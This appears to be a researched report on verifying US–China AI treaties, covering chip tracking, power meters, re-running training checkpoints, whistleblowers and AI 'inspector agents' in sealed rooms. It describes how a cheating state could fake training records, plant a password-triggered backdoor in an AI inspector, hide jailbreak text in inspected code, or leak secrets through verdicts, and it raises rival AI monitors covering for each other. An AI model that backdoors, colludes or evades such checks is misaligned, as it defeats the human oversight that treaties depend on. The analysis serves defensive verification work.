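Smugglers need to make a profit, and chips that might stop working or reveal their location are harder to sell. Every extra precaution also reduces the profit. Officials do not have to catch every shipment, because the risk of losing some may be enough to deter a dealer. A government hiding a military project does not have to fear its own police and would accept much higher costs.

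A state that owns the data centre can also keep the chips for years, choose what they connect to and decide when foreigners may enter. If its laboratory extracted a chip's secret key, an ordinary computer placed where the chip is supposed to be could use the key to answer location checks while the chip worked elsewhere.

Confidential computing is the most mature of these tools, but its makers designed it for cloud customers who want the protection to work, and generally treated sophisticated physical attacks as outside its scope. Under a treaty, the machine's owner may want the protection to fail. In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that defeated it on widely used server processors.

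Attacking chips one at a time is slow, however. A state laboratory with ten teams, each taking a day to extract one key, would need nearly three years to get through 10,000 chips. Ansari therefore considers a compromised supply chain more serious, since a hidden change at the design stage or in the factory could affect a whole production run. A flaw in the common design would be just as bad, because someone who found it could use it on every chip.

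By Ansari's standard, treaty hardware should therefore be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Sampling makes this practical. If Norvia had altered 10,000 of its 200,000 declared chips, an inspector who opened 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). Norvia could improve its odds by altering only a few hundred, but these would add little to a secret project. Sampling would not reveal a change made to every chip in the factory unless inspectors had a trustworthy original for comparison. Inspectors also have to enter the building to take the samples, so even treaty hardware that can withstand a state's attempts to cheat relies on human visits.

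### Backdoors, and chips made in China

China already suspects that American chips can be used against their owners. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports chip tracking, quotes the company's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

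heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* gave the suspicion some support. It relayed a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers. A tracker slipped into a crate is a different thing from a backdoor in a chip, but Chinese officials would have reason to ask what else was inside.

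The Action Fund tells critics that the Chip Security Act explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or a block on use in certain places. That may reassure foreign buyers, but it also means the Act would do nothing to bring about the switches that AI 2040 depends on.

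American law cannot control chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes in China, and most published mechanisms use an Nvidia chip as their model. A treaty would need equivalent mechanisms in Chinese chips. A manufacturer that secretly kept copies of its chips' keys could forge signed statements from any of them. Washington would worry about Huawei doing this, as Beijing would about Nvidia. To guard against it, the two governments could generate the keys together, or give every chip one key from each side and require both signatures. They could also take finished chips apart and compare them with a published design. All of these measures would require access to each other's factories. AI 2040 assumes such access for auditing, but neither country now offers it.

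Ansari also warns that the United States and its allies can impose mechanisms on the world's chips only while they dominate advanced manufacturing, and that this dominance could fade between about 2032 and 2036. This deadline matters a great deal if Washington hopes to have the mechanisms in place before China agrees to anything, but less for an agreement that China has signed, since Beijing could order its own firms to comply.

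### How long a new design takes to spread

Ansari adopts an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to reach users. If the work began in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The deal in AI 2040 starts before then, around 2029. In AI 2027, superintelligences replace the world's chips within several months.

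In a simple model of the second stage, every chip lasts exactly five years, in line with the lifetime one reader of AI 2040 suggested, and the world's stock has been doubling every year, so about half of all chips are less than a year old. Every chip made from now on has the new design. The table compares a world where the stock keeps doubling with one where a treaty caps it at today's level and factories only replace chips that wear out.

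| Years after the switch | Old chips still running | New design's share, stock doubling | New design's share, stock capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 52% | 3% |
| 2 | 90% | 77% | 10% |
| 3 | 77% | 90% | 23% |
| 4 | 52% | 97% | 48% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If the number of chips grows rapidly, the new design makes up most of the stock within a year. Under a cap, this takes more than four years because few existing chips are old enough to need replacing. If a halt treaty limited production, the hardware it relies on would therefore take longest to spread, unless the treaty required owners to scrap working chips.

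But the share is a misleading measure of safety, because the number of old chips falls equally slowly in both worlds. If the switch came at the start of 2029, with AI 2040's 200 million H100-equivalents in use, about 104 million chips without the new mechanism would still be running four years later. That is 200 times as many as in the secret project under the dam. They would be only 3% of the total in the world that kept growing, but inspectors would have to watch all of them by other means. The wait would be even longer if chips lasted more than five years.

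Updating existing chips would be much quicker. Petrie, who used to write firmware (a chip's built-in software) at Intel, told AI Frontiers that adding location checks would not be much work for Nvidia, since the chips already have the necessary hardware. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Foundation for American Innovation hopes an update could locate chips that have already left the country.

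It could do so only if the owner installed the update and connected the chip to a network, which a smuggler has good reason to avoid. At declared sites, inspectors could watch the installation and later use attestation to check that nobody had reversed it. An update could also make some use of the existing counters, but it cannot add security blocks or fuses to a finished chip.

Because FlexHEG's guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip, engineers might be able to build an enclosure for servers already in use. They would need a version for each common type of server, with room for its cooling and cables. Both governments would also have to trust whoever sealed the enclosures.

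## Inspecting data centres from outside the chip: what works in 2026

A government that doesn't trust the other side's chips can monitor a data centre without relying on checks built into them. Its inspectors can attach their own instruments to the cables and power lines, repeat some of the work on machines they control, and question the staff. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think this avoids the worst security problems of built-in checks. Chip designers put speed first, but engineers can keep a monitoring device simple, buy its parts from suppliers the inspectors trust, and fit it to servers already in use. This could also save a lot of money, because replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion if they turned out to have a security flaw that no update could fix.

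### Taps and meters

Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, would record the most if they sat between individual chips. But those links carry about a terabyte a second and often use designs the manufacturer keeps secret, so engineers would have to redesign some of the data centre's most advanced hardware to tap them. Links between servers carry roughly a tenth as much and are easier to tap, but a tap there misses data exchanged between chips in the same server.

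Even a tap between servers would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. If River's 100,000 chips sat eight to a server, its taps would collect more than a petabyte a second in total, so inspectors could keep only random samples. If Norvia encrypted the traffic, they would also need its decryption keys. Interpreting the samples is harder still. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed showing from tapped traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program as an unsolved problem.

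Power meters are simpler. Thousands of chips work in step during training, so a data centre's power use is high and swings widely. Running finished models for users tends to draw less power, more evenly. Janet Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says in Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* that researchers in early work can use such signals to tell the two apart without touching the data, but perhaps not to identify which model someone is training. According to the Institute for Progress, telling them apart may be trivial when the operator has nothing to hide, but nobody knows whether it would work against deliberate disguise. Port could run dummy calculations to smooth out the swings, though this would waste some of its chips' time.

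Meters also help inspectors check that the declared work accounts for all the computing. If that work accounted for only 95% of what Port's 60,000 chips could have done, the equivalent of 3,000 chips would be free for other work. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would take more than two and a half years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only ten days to reach the halt treaty's ceiling of 10^24. Baker and colleagues therefore think outside devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

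Norvia also has reason to worry about a rival's equipment, since a tap could be used to spy and a meter could hide a way to sabotage the power supply. The two countries could agree on one published design, scan each device, take some apart at random, and keep them all off the internet.

### One training run, from declaration to verdict

Suppose Norvia declares that a training run at River will use 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under its treaty's limit. The run will use all 100,000 chips for 26 days. Before it starts, Norvia registers its training code and data, and the inspectors supply random numbers that set the model's starting values and the order of the data.

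Every six minutes, River saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the partly trained model. This divides the run into 6,250 segments. Norvia keeps the checkpoints but gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, so it can't rewrite the record later. Meanwhile, taps and meters record what River is doing.

The inspectors then choose 60 segments at random. For each, Norvia brings the starting checkpoint and the data into a jointly trusted facility, where chips repeat the six minutes of training and compare the result with Norvia's next checkpoint. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting country supplies and operates the chips, while Norvia controls the outer room. Norvia can block radio signals, search people for storage devices and restrict what information leaves the building, ideally to just the verdict. With 1,000 chips, the facility needs ten hours to repeat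 each six-minute segment and 25 days for all 60, about as long as the run itself.

If a share f of the segments is false and the inspectors re-run n of them, their chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Segments re-run | Time on 1,000 chips | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | If 1% are false | If 5% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 days | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 60 | 25 days | 6% | 45% | 95% |
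| 300 | 125 days | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A small fraud is hard to catch but gains little. Falsifying 1% of this run would free 9 × 10^23 FLOP for Norvia. To assemble a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP, it would have to falsify 1% of each of 111 declared runs of this size, and the inspectors would have a 45% chance of catching each fraud. A small fraud matters more under the halt treaty, where 9 × 10^23 FLOP is almost enough for a run at the treaty's ceiling.

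The number of segments the inspectors re-run matters more than the share of the work they repeat. If River saved a checkpoint every hour, the same facility could repeat only six segments in 25 days, and its chance of catching a 5% fraud would fall from 95% to 26%. Frequent checkpoints take up a lot of storage, but it costs little compared with 100,000 chips. At about 14 bytes per parameter, enough to resume training, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take up 14 terabytes, and the checkpoints for the whole run would take up nearly 90 petabytes.

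Re-running can show that the declared work happened, but not that nothing else did. Suppose Norvia trained the model for 58 days, using more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but declared only the first 26 days. Every declared segment would reproduce correctly. But River uses about 140 megawatts at full load, so the meters would show 194 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and the declared run would account for only 87. Norvia would have to attribute the difference to other work, which the inspectors could also sample.

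### How to fool a re-run

Norvia could try to pass the checks with a false record. It might secretly improve a model elsewhere, then insert it into the middle of the declared run. Only one of the 6,250 segments would fail to reproduce, and checking 60 segments at random would have about a 1% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest running tests that need little computation on every segment, for example to see whether the model's parameters ever change abruptly.

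A subtler way for Norvia to cheat is to submit a fake training program that copies finished parameters out of the data. Re-running it would reproduce Norvia's checkpoints exactly. The random starting values and data order make this much harder. Inspectors can also test whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the most recent training data, as normally happens during training. Researchers have tried these defences in only a few experiments.

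They also work less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, often from examples it has generated itself. Nobody can shuffle those examples in advance, because the model hasn't produced them yet. This is a serious gap because developers of frontier models now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

Norvia could also pad its declaration with calculations it never performed and use the spare time for a secret project. The inspectors would notice only if they worked out that the declared program was needlessly wasteful, which may be difficult with unfamiliar code.

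Honest work can fail a re-run too, because the same program can give slightly different results on different hardware, or even on the same chip. In some experiments, the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. If one honest segment in a thousand failed by chance, a set of 60 checks would produce a false alarm about 6% of the time. The inspectors could re-run the failed segment before accusing anyone.

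Differences between chips could be a bigger obstacle for the United States and China. American inspectors might not trust a Huawei chip even in a building they controlled. They could ask the Chinese developer to convert its code for a chip they did trust, or simulate the Huawei chip in software. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed thought simulation would take around 10,000 times as much computation. At that rate, a segment that took ten hours on real chips would take 11 years.

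### Asking the people who work there

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. Under a whistleblower programme, staff could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations so that they would recognise false statements. They could also meet inspectors regularly in person. Governments could offer rewards and accept anonymous reports. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts.

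If 287 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. For a team of 30, it would be 26%. Norvia could therefore use a small group of loyal people and watch them closely. AI is also reducing the number of people a project needs. The Institute for Progress cites a simple forecast by the evaluator METR that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Builders, electricians and managers would still know something, but perhaps not what the chips were being used to train.

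Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, and *AI 2040* hopes for them. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Resident inspectors would see much more than occasional visitors would. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, a plan it calls "Whole-Lab Inspection". The inspectors could read the companies' records but not change them. Much of this record already exists, according to the essay, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes. The inspectors might start with the jobs using the most compute and ask what each one was for. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision.

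But the companies' own systems produce those records. If a government was behind the cheating, it could order a company to falsify them, just as it could order a chipmaker to hand over secret keys. Inspectors would have to compare the logs with meters they trusted and with what the staff told them. A forged record of a month's work at a busy laboratory would have to match thousands of messages, and many employees would have to keep quiet.

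### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers and argue that a full version of any one of them could verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records signed by the chips | Rivals may control how the chips are designed or made |
| Network taps | Samples of traffic between chips or servers | The best positions need redesigned hardware |
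| Analog sensors, with re-running | Power use and repeated segments of work | Margins of error and false records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

They call the layers "largely independent". This seems most accurate for devices and people, since a flaw in a meter doesn't make an engineer any less likely to talk. People also help protect the devices, because tampering with thousands of them would require accomplices who might talk. Chip features and outside devices are also fairly independent if different suppliers make them.

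Norvia has to let both taps and sensors into the building, and the inspectors may analyse the data from both in the same trusted facility, so someone who compromised that facility could defeat both. A small team that kept its secrets could likewise defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Only intelligence agencies can do their part without Norvia's cooperation.

If each of six independent layers had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. If taps always failed together with sensors, and whistleblower programmes with interviews, the six layers would be equivalent to four, which would miss the cheat 6% of the time.

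Inspectors can't find undeclared sites with taps and meters, so they would still have to track chips from the factory onwards or rely on sealed servers that run only approved work.

### How long it would take

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that an agreement regulating the work of data centres could not yet be verified, but that five years of serious effort would make it verifiable. Elsewhere in the report, they put the time needed at "within a few years". They assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work. One scheme they consider workable combines simple monitoring hardware with a jointly verified data centre like the neutral one described earlier.

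Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, sorts them by readiness but gives no dates. Low-tech inspections, using chip counts and cameras, could begin almost immediately. Logging computing work, re-running some of it and measuring power could help show that nobody was training a large model, but these methods are hard to make robust against a government determined to cheat. Chips that can resist such a government still need to be developed.

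These estimates are compatible, because the quick methods require far more access. The five-year estimate also depends on a serious effort, which had hardly begun by the summer of 2026. The Institute for Progress wrote that summer that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification, by some optimistic measures. If the five years started in January 2027, they would end in late 2031, more than two years after *AI 2040*'s deal begins. Scott Alexander's estimate of one to two years would fit the scenario if the work began soon and went well.

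Manufacturing could take much of that time. To keep margins of error small, inspectors might need a tap or sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Using one per rack would be much quicker but less precise.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools still weren't ready as of 1 December. David thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

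Much of the current work aims to show that a data centre is running only permitted models. This is easier than checking training, since inspectors can re-run a sample of users' requests without following a model through weeks of changes. *AI 2040* recommends starting there and adding checks on training later. But Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into this approach. If governments can check only which models are running, they can verify a complete pause in training but not a slower pace. The Institute for Progress is similarly concerned that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

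### What the two camps disagree about

AI Frontiers argues that a slowdown needs no new technology, while the Institute for Progress wants a large programme to develop it, but they agree on much of the engineering. AI Frontiers accepts that devices designed to protect secrets can't yet withstand a determined state. The Institute for Progress accepts that governments could probably make an agreement reliable today with large-scale inspections or by shutting down data centres. They disagree about whether the United States and China would, or should, let a rival inspect that much.

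AI Frontiers argues that they would have little to lose. Researchers change employers, publish their work and discuss discoveries on internal message boards, and states can bribe staff or hack the companies, so a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets anyway. The Institute for Progress agrees that well-resourced states can already steal model weights, but it wants the government to stop them. It also hopes to extend the American lead in AI models from about eight months to more than two years. A government that followed this advice would be very unlikely to invite Chinese officials to read its companies' code.

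The optimists' case is reasonable for ordinary training methods. The Institute for Progress attributes the eight-month lead to a roughly tenfold advantage in compute, which inspectors couldn't take with them. But a resident inspector would see the whole research programme as it developed, whereas a spy gets only fragments. The optimists' argument is weakest for the army's plans at Hill and users' conversations at Port, because the theft of trade secrets doesn't justify revealing those too.

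On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress describes an X-ray scanner that checked railway cars leaving a Soviet missile factory under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It measured a missile's diameter, which was enough to identify a banned type, without exposing the parts of the design that the Soviet Union wanted to keep secret. A power meter at Port could also check compliance without exposing secrets if researchers could make it hard to fool.

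How good the devices have to be is partly a political choice. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear verification to argue that negotiators should avoid worst-case thinking. It also recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Avoiding worst-case thinking is easier when a small violation gains little, as under Norvia's limit of 10^26 FLOP, than when a single hidden run could give the cheat a decisive lead.

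### Pilots, money and the July statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to deliberately slow automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The Institute for Progress later counted more than 1,300 signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the message as companies. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, which is a much smaller commitment than slowing down.

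Two small companies are already testing equipment. Amodo, a hardware firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and that it is working on power analysis and ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them. That team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results are more useful than a company's own demonstration.

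Interest is also growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May of over 100 researchers and engineers, twice as many people as the Institute for Progress estimates work in the whole field. The programme covered more than treaties, and many attendees presumably work mainly on computer security.

Baker and colleagues found very little funding: $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms announced in 2025. A single rack-scale AI system can cost over $3 million, and the Institute for Progress thinks an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. The AI Futures Project expects the first batch of monitoring hardware for its plan to cost billions.

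The Institute for Progress proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) to coordinate the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would lead it jointly with industry. The consortium would set targets, pay technical teams, provide test hardware and offer prizes. In its most ambitious contest, each team would run a cluster of less than one megawatt, enough for about 700 H100s, under a series of mock treaties. Teams could win money by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated.

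A contest would expose weaknesses much faster than design reviews, although the Institute for Progress concedes that none could match the efforts of a major intelligence service. It also admits that American government involvement might make other countries trust the equipment less, but considers speed more important. That choice could damage a treaty with China, since Chinese engineers would want to examine anything American officials had helped design before it went into a Chinese data centre.

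AIVEC would also coordinate a fully verifiable data centre, to show that all the parts work together on frontier AI at an acceptable cost. Intelligence agencies would try to evade its checks. The Institute for Progress wants this data centre kept separate from a proposed high-security one for protecting model weights, because some monitoring equipment gives thieves more ways to get in. A treaty data centre holding valuable models would face the same conflict between monitoring and security.

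No government or company appears to have tried the whole procedure at full scale, which would involve a frontier training run, outside devices, a jointly trusted facility and a host that is trying to cheat. Amodo's rack holds at most a few dozen chips, and River would fill a couple of thousand such racks. The Institute for Progress thinks even a complete prototype of the verifiable data centre will probably take a series of pilot projects.

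## AI systems as treaty inspectors

A working treaty would produce more evidence than people could read. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects inspectors to screen millions of computing jobs a day, even if they take only sparse samples. Cankaya would leave most of this screening to software, including AI "inspector agents".

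Scenarios and proposals give AI four jobs. It could sort inspection data, such as satellite pictures. It could read a rival's secrets and report only yes or no. It could watch other AIs for forbidden behaviour. Or states could build their own AIs to refuse any order that breaks the treaty.

| Job | Who has to trust the AI | Hardest thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting data | The inspecting country | Whether a cheat can disguise its work from the software |
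| Reading secrets | Both countries | Whether someone trained a hidden loyalty into the AI |
| Watching other AIs | Both countries | Whether the AIs would cover for each other |
| Obeying the treaty | Mainly the other country | Whether the owner has removed the rule |

### Sorting pictures, signals and computing jobs

Nuclear inspectors already use AI to sort monitoring data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how the organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining readings of ground tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. The International Atomic Energy Agency is applying AI to remote monitoring, where software can flag anything unusual in camera footage. Researchers have also used AI with heat-sensing satellite images, with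 some early promise, but the software struggles to find nuclear sites by itself because states disguise them.

Unlike earthquakes, computing jobs can be deliberately disguised, for instance with dummy calculations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest that software might still tell jobs apart by their power use if the host briefly let inspectors see its code. The inspectors would then know which job had produced which readings and could train their software on real examples, though only from jobs the host was willing to show.

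The inspecting country can run the sorting software on its own computers, so its rival doesn't have to trust the AI. Mistakes would mostly waste staff time. If the software screened a million jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have 1,000 false alarms to examine. At five minutes each, that would take about ten people working full time.

### Inside the sealed room

Suppose Norvia's rival wants to know whether the training code at River uses a banned method. A human expert could read the code, but would remember it. Scher and Thiergart suggest an "evaluations bot" that both countries trust. It could run experiments on a secret model, or retrain the model to test it, then report only a result that reveals no secrets. They estimate that such AI review would take one to four years to develop. Cankaya's paper describes a room where such an inspector could work, and *If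 you can't trust then verify* explains the same design for non-specialists.

The two countries first agree on the question, the permitted answers and the inspector's instructions. Each records a fingerprint of the inspector's weights. They then set up a small room inside River, perhaps with only three racks of computers, and cut it off from every outside network. Norvia, its rival and a third party each trust a different rack. The racks come from different suppliers, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all of them.

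The rival sends its request over a one-way optical link, and Norvia then supplies the code. The code's fingerprint has to match one that the rival's taps recorded when the code crossed River's network, which prevents Norvia from handing over a clean version.

A copy of the inspector on each rack reads the code and reaches a verdict. The racks compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. An agreed verdict passes through a relay that Norvia controls. The relay can send it on at a random moment, so the rival learns nothing from the delay. Glass splitters copy the signal to both countries, which lets Norvia see exactly what leaves and the rival check that the relay hasn't changed the verdict.

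After an inspection, staff erase the AI inspector and everything it has read. Cankaya describes a way to prove the erasure, in which staff fill the machine's memory with random data until there is no room for anything else, then request randomly chosen pieces of that data. A machine that had kept some of its old contents could not hold all the new data, so it would answer some requests wrongly or late. The procedure takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for the slower drives.

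The design relies on glass and lenses because both countries can examine them under a microscope. There is no accepted way to prove that a chip has no hidden flaw, and in three decades nuclear arms-control researchers have built only extremely simple electronics that both sides could trust.

### How much a yes or no can leak

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, contains 16 trillion bits, so a thief receiving 10,000 such answers a day would need more than four million years to copy it.

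Smaller secrets are much easier to steal. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from a million, because 2^20 is just over a million. If Hill held a military plan, three answers could reveal which of eight dates it named. Even an honest inspector could reveal a secret if the rival kept choosing new questions. The rival could ask whether a run used more than 50,000 chips, then more than 75,000, halving the range of possible numbers each time. Both countries therefore need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them.

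A dishonest inspector could also leak information through faults. If the rival's rack deliberately gives a wrong verdict, the racks disagree and no answer comes out. Cankaya counts each such event as one leaked bit and wants the two countries to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. But a rare fault can convey more than one bit if the rival can see which check failed. With 10,000 checks and at most one fault, there are 10,001 possible outcomes, enough to convey log2(10,001), or about 13 bits. The table shows how long a dishonest inspector would need to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

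| Rule | Most the rival could learn | Time to leak the key |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 answers a day, no limit on faults | 10,000 bits a day | 37 minutes |
| 10,000 answers a day, at most ten faults a day | 111 bits a day | 3 days |
| 10,000 answers a day, at most one fault a day | 13 bits a day | 20 days |
| One combined answer a day, at most one fault a month | 5 bits a month | Over 4 years |

A combined answer would report only whether all of the day's checks had passed, which is usually all the rival needs. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, if n random checks find no violation, the rival can be 95% sure that violations make up less than 3/n of the work. With 10,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.03%. This assumes that the inspector detects every violation it checks. If it detected only one in ten, the limit would be 0.3%. If the combined answer was a fail, the rival would need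 a further procedure to find out which job had caused it.

A written report would be much harder to control. An inspector that could choose between two equally natural wordings in 100 places could hide 100 bits in a harmless-looking page. Leaks might also happen by accident. In the experiments in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), an AI with a secret word tries to write a text without revealing it, and a second AI tries to guess the word. In some versions, the guesser is told to look for topics the text seems to avoid.

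*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested a task closer to an inspector's work. Models received a secret code with orders to protect it, then answered ordinary requests, and the researchers trained a decoder to recover the code from the answers. Against two of the models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the decoder did no better than chance at the secret length tested, however many examples it had. This is reassuring about accidental leaks, but these models were told to keep the secret, and a government that wanted to spy would train its inspector to leak information.

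### Looking for a hidden loyalty

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that code is preferable to human inspectors because everyone can examine code down to the byte and prove that it is correct for its purpose. Its example is a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect a program before it ran on private data from several organisations.

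The argument holds for ordinary programs, such as one that compares fingerprints, but not for an AI inspector. As with Consensus-1, a matching fingerprint wouldn't show how the inspector will behave.

The main worry is how the inspector was trained. Whoever trained it could have given it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a password triggers. If Norvia had planted one, it could get any code approved by adding a comment that contained the password. Random tests would almost certainly miss the backdoor. A 40-bit password has about a trillion possible values, so a million random tests would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one.

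The inspector's instructions can be public, but it also reads the code under inspection, which Norvia writes. Norvia could hide a message in that code to persuade the inspector to give a clean verdict. Scher and Thiergart think AI reviewers would need to be more resistant to such jailbreaks. Norvia also has a good reason to ask for a copy of the inspector's weights, because it wants to check them for a backdoor that would help its rival spy. But with a copy, Norvia could test code in private until it found some that fooled the inspector.

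Researchers are developing ways to find out what a model conceals. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, a police technique that relies on a guilty suspect reacting differently to the true detail of a crime than to plausible false ones. The adapted test compares a model's internal activity on the possible answers. This distinguishes a model that is hiding an answer from one that never knew it. However, the test works only on models that nobody has trained to evade it, and a government that planted a backdoor in a model would have every reason to train it to evade the test too.

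*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes a method in which an AI auditor reconstructs a secret constraint on another model's behaviour. The auditor sees a list of word fragments drawn from the model's internal features. If it decides that they clearly point to at least one specific word, it guesses the word, and each guess has to continue the words it has already recovered. This method looks for something the model knows, but an AI inspector's loyalty to one country might only be a tendency to judge that country's code more leniently, in which case there might be no secret word to find.

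### Who inspects the inspector?

Using AI systems as treaty inspectors can seem circular. Countries would use them because people can't check all the evidence themselves, but then people have to check the AI. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem.

The two countries could use an older, weaker model that is unlikely to be capable of elaborate deception and that both have had time to study. It would miss more violations. If it recognised a violation in one sample out of five, 20 independent samples would still give it a 99% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8^20). But if Norvia used a method that the model couldn't understand, checking 20 samples would be no better than checking one.

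Cankaya describes a way to re-run calculations using a simple trusted computer and a powerful untrusted one. The simple computer gives the powerful one the inputs but not the result Norvia claimed, then compares the two results itself. The powerful computer can't fake a match with a number it has never received. This works for arithmetic, which has a definite answer, but whether a training method counts as banned is a matter of judgement, so the simple computer would have nothing to compare.

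Each country could also bring its own inspector. The rival would trust its own AI's verdict, and Norvia wouldn't need to trust that AI because it could see everything that left the room. However, Norvia could build its inspector to answer "compliant" every time. If a verdict could leave the room only when both inspectors agreed, Norvia could then block any finding of a violation. In Cankaya's design, a disagreement triggers an investigation, so blocking a finding would at least raise an alarm. But honest inspectors would sometimes disagree too. If two different models were each wrong in 1% of cases, independently, they would disagree about 200 times in 10,000 checks.

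With three different inspectors and a majority vote, the verdict would be wrong about three times in 10,000. This again assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, and models trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes. Running the same model on all three racks would avoid disagreements, but it would protect only against tampered hardware, because a backdoor in the weights would produce the same false verdict on every rack.

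Checking old records with better software may help more than adding inspectors. Norvia has to keep its records, and the rival can ask to see them after the software improves. To cheat, Norvia would therefore have to fool AI inspectors that don't exist yet. The risk of being caught later should deter a project that takes years, but not a breakout that is over in weeks.

The chain of checks on hardware ends with a piece of glass that an engineer can look at, but there is nothing comparable for an AI's judgement. An AI inspector therefore seems much better suited to raising alarms for people to investigate than to clearing a country by itself.

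### AIs that watch other AIs

*AI 2040* relies on AI monitors for the expert-level systems it allows in the mid-2030s. As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, models from other companies and countries watch everything these systems do and report anything suspicious to people. Security staff keep testing the arrangement, with help from AIs that pretend to be misaligned. In *AI 2027*, the rival AIs have more in common with each other than with either government, which weakens the case for using a rival country's model as a monitor, even though its owner would want to know about any trouble. Monitoring is already imperfect for today's frontier models, and Scott Alexander accepts that these measures would not control a true superintelligence, which is why the plan puts off building one.

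Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler monitor, which they thought engineers could build in one to two years. Norvia's rival supplies a classifier, a small model that labels each request to an AI and each answer as "permitted" or "not permitted". Norvia has to run it at Port but can't see how it decides. An international committee, cut off from outside networks, examines whatever the classifier flags. The classifier would probably add less than 10% to the cost of running the models.

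A classifier could miss most violations and still detect a forbidden project. If the project needed 1,000 requests and the classifier had a 1% chance of catching each one, it would almost certainly catch at least one (1 − 0.99^1000 is over 99.99%). This overstates the protection, because a wording that got past the classifier once would probably work again. The classifier also needs a rule it can apply. A ban on all discussion of cybersecurity is easier to enforce than a ban on helping with cyberattacks, but it would hinder people defending their networks.

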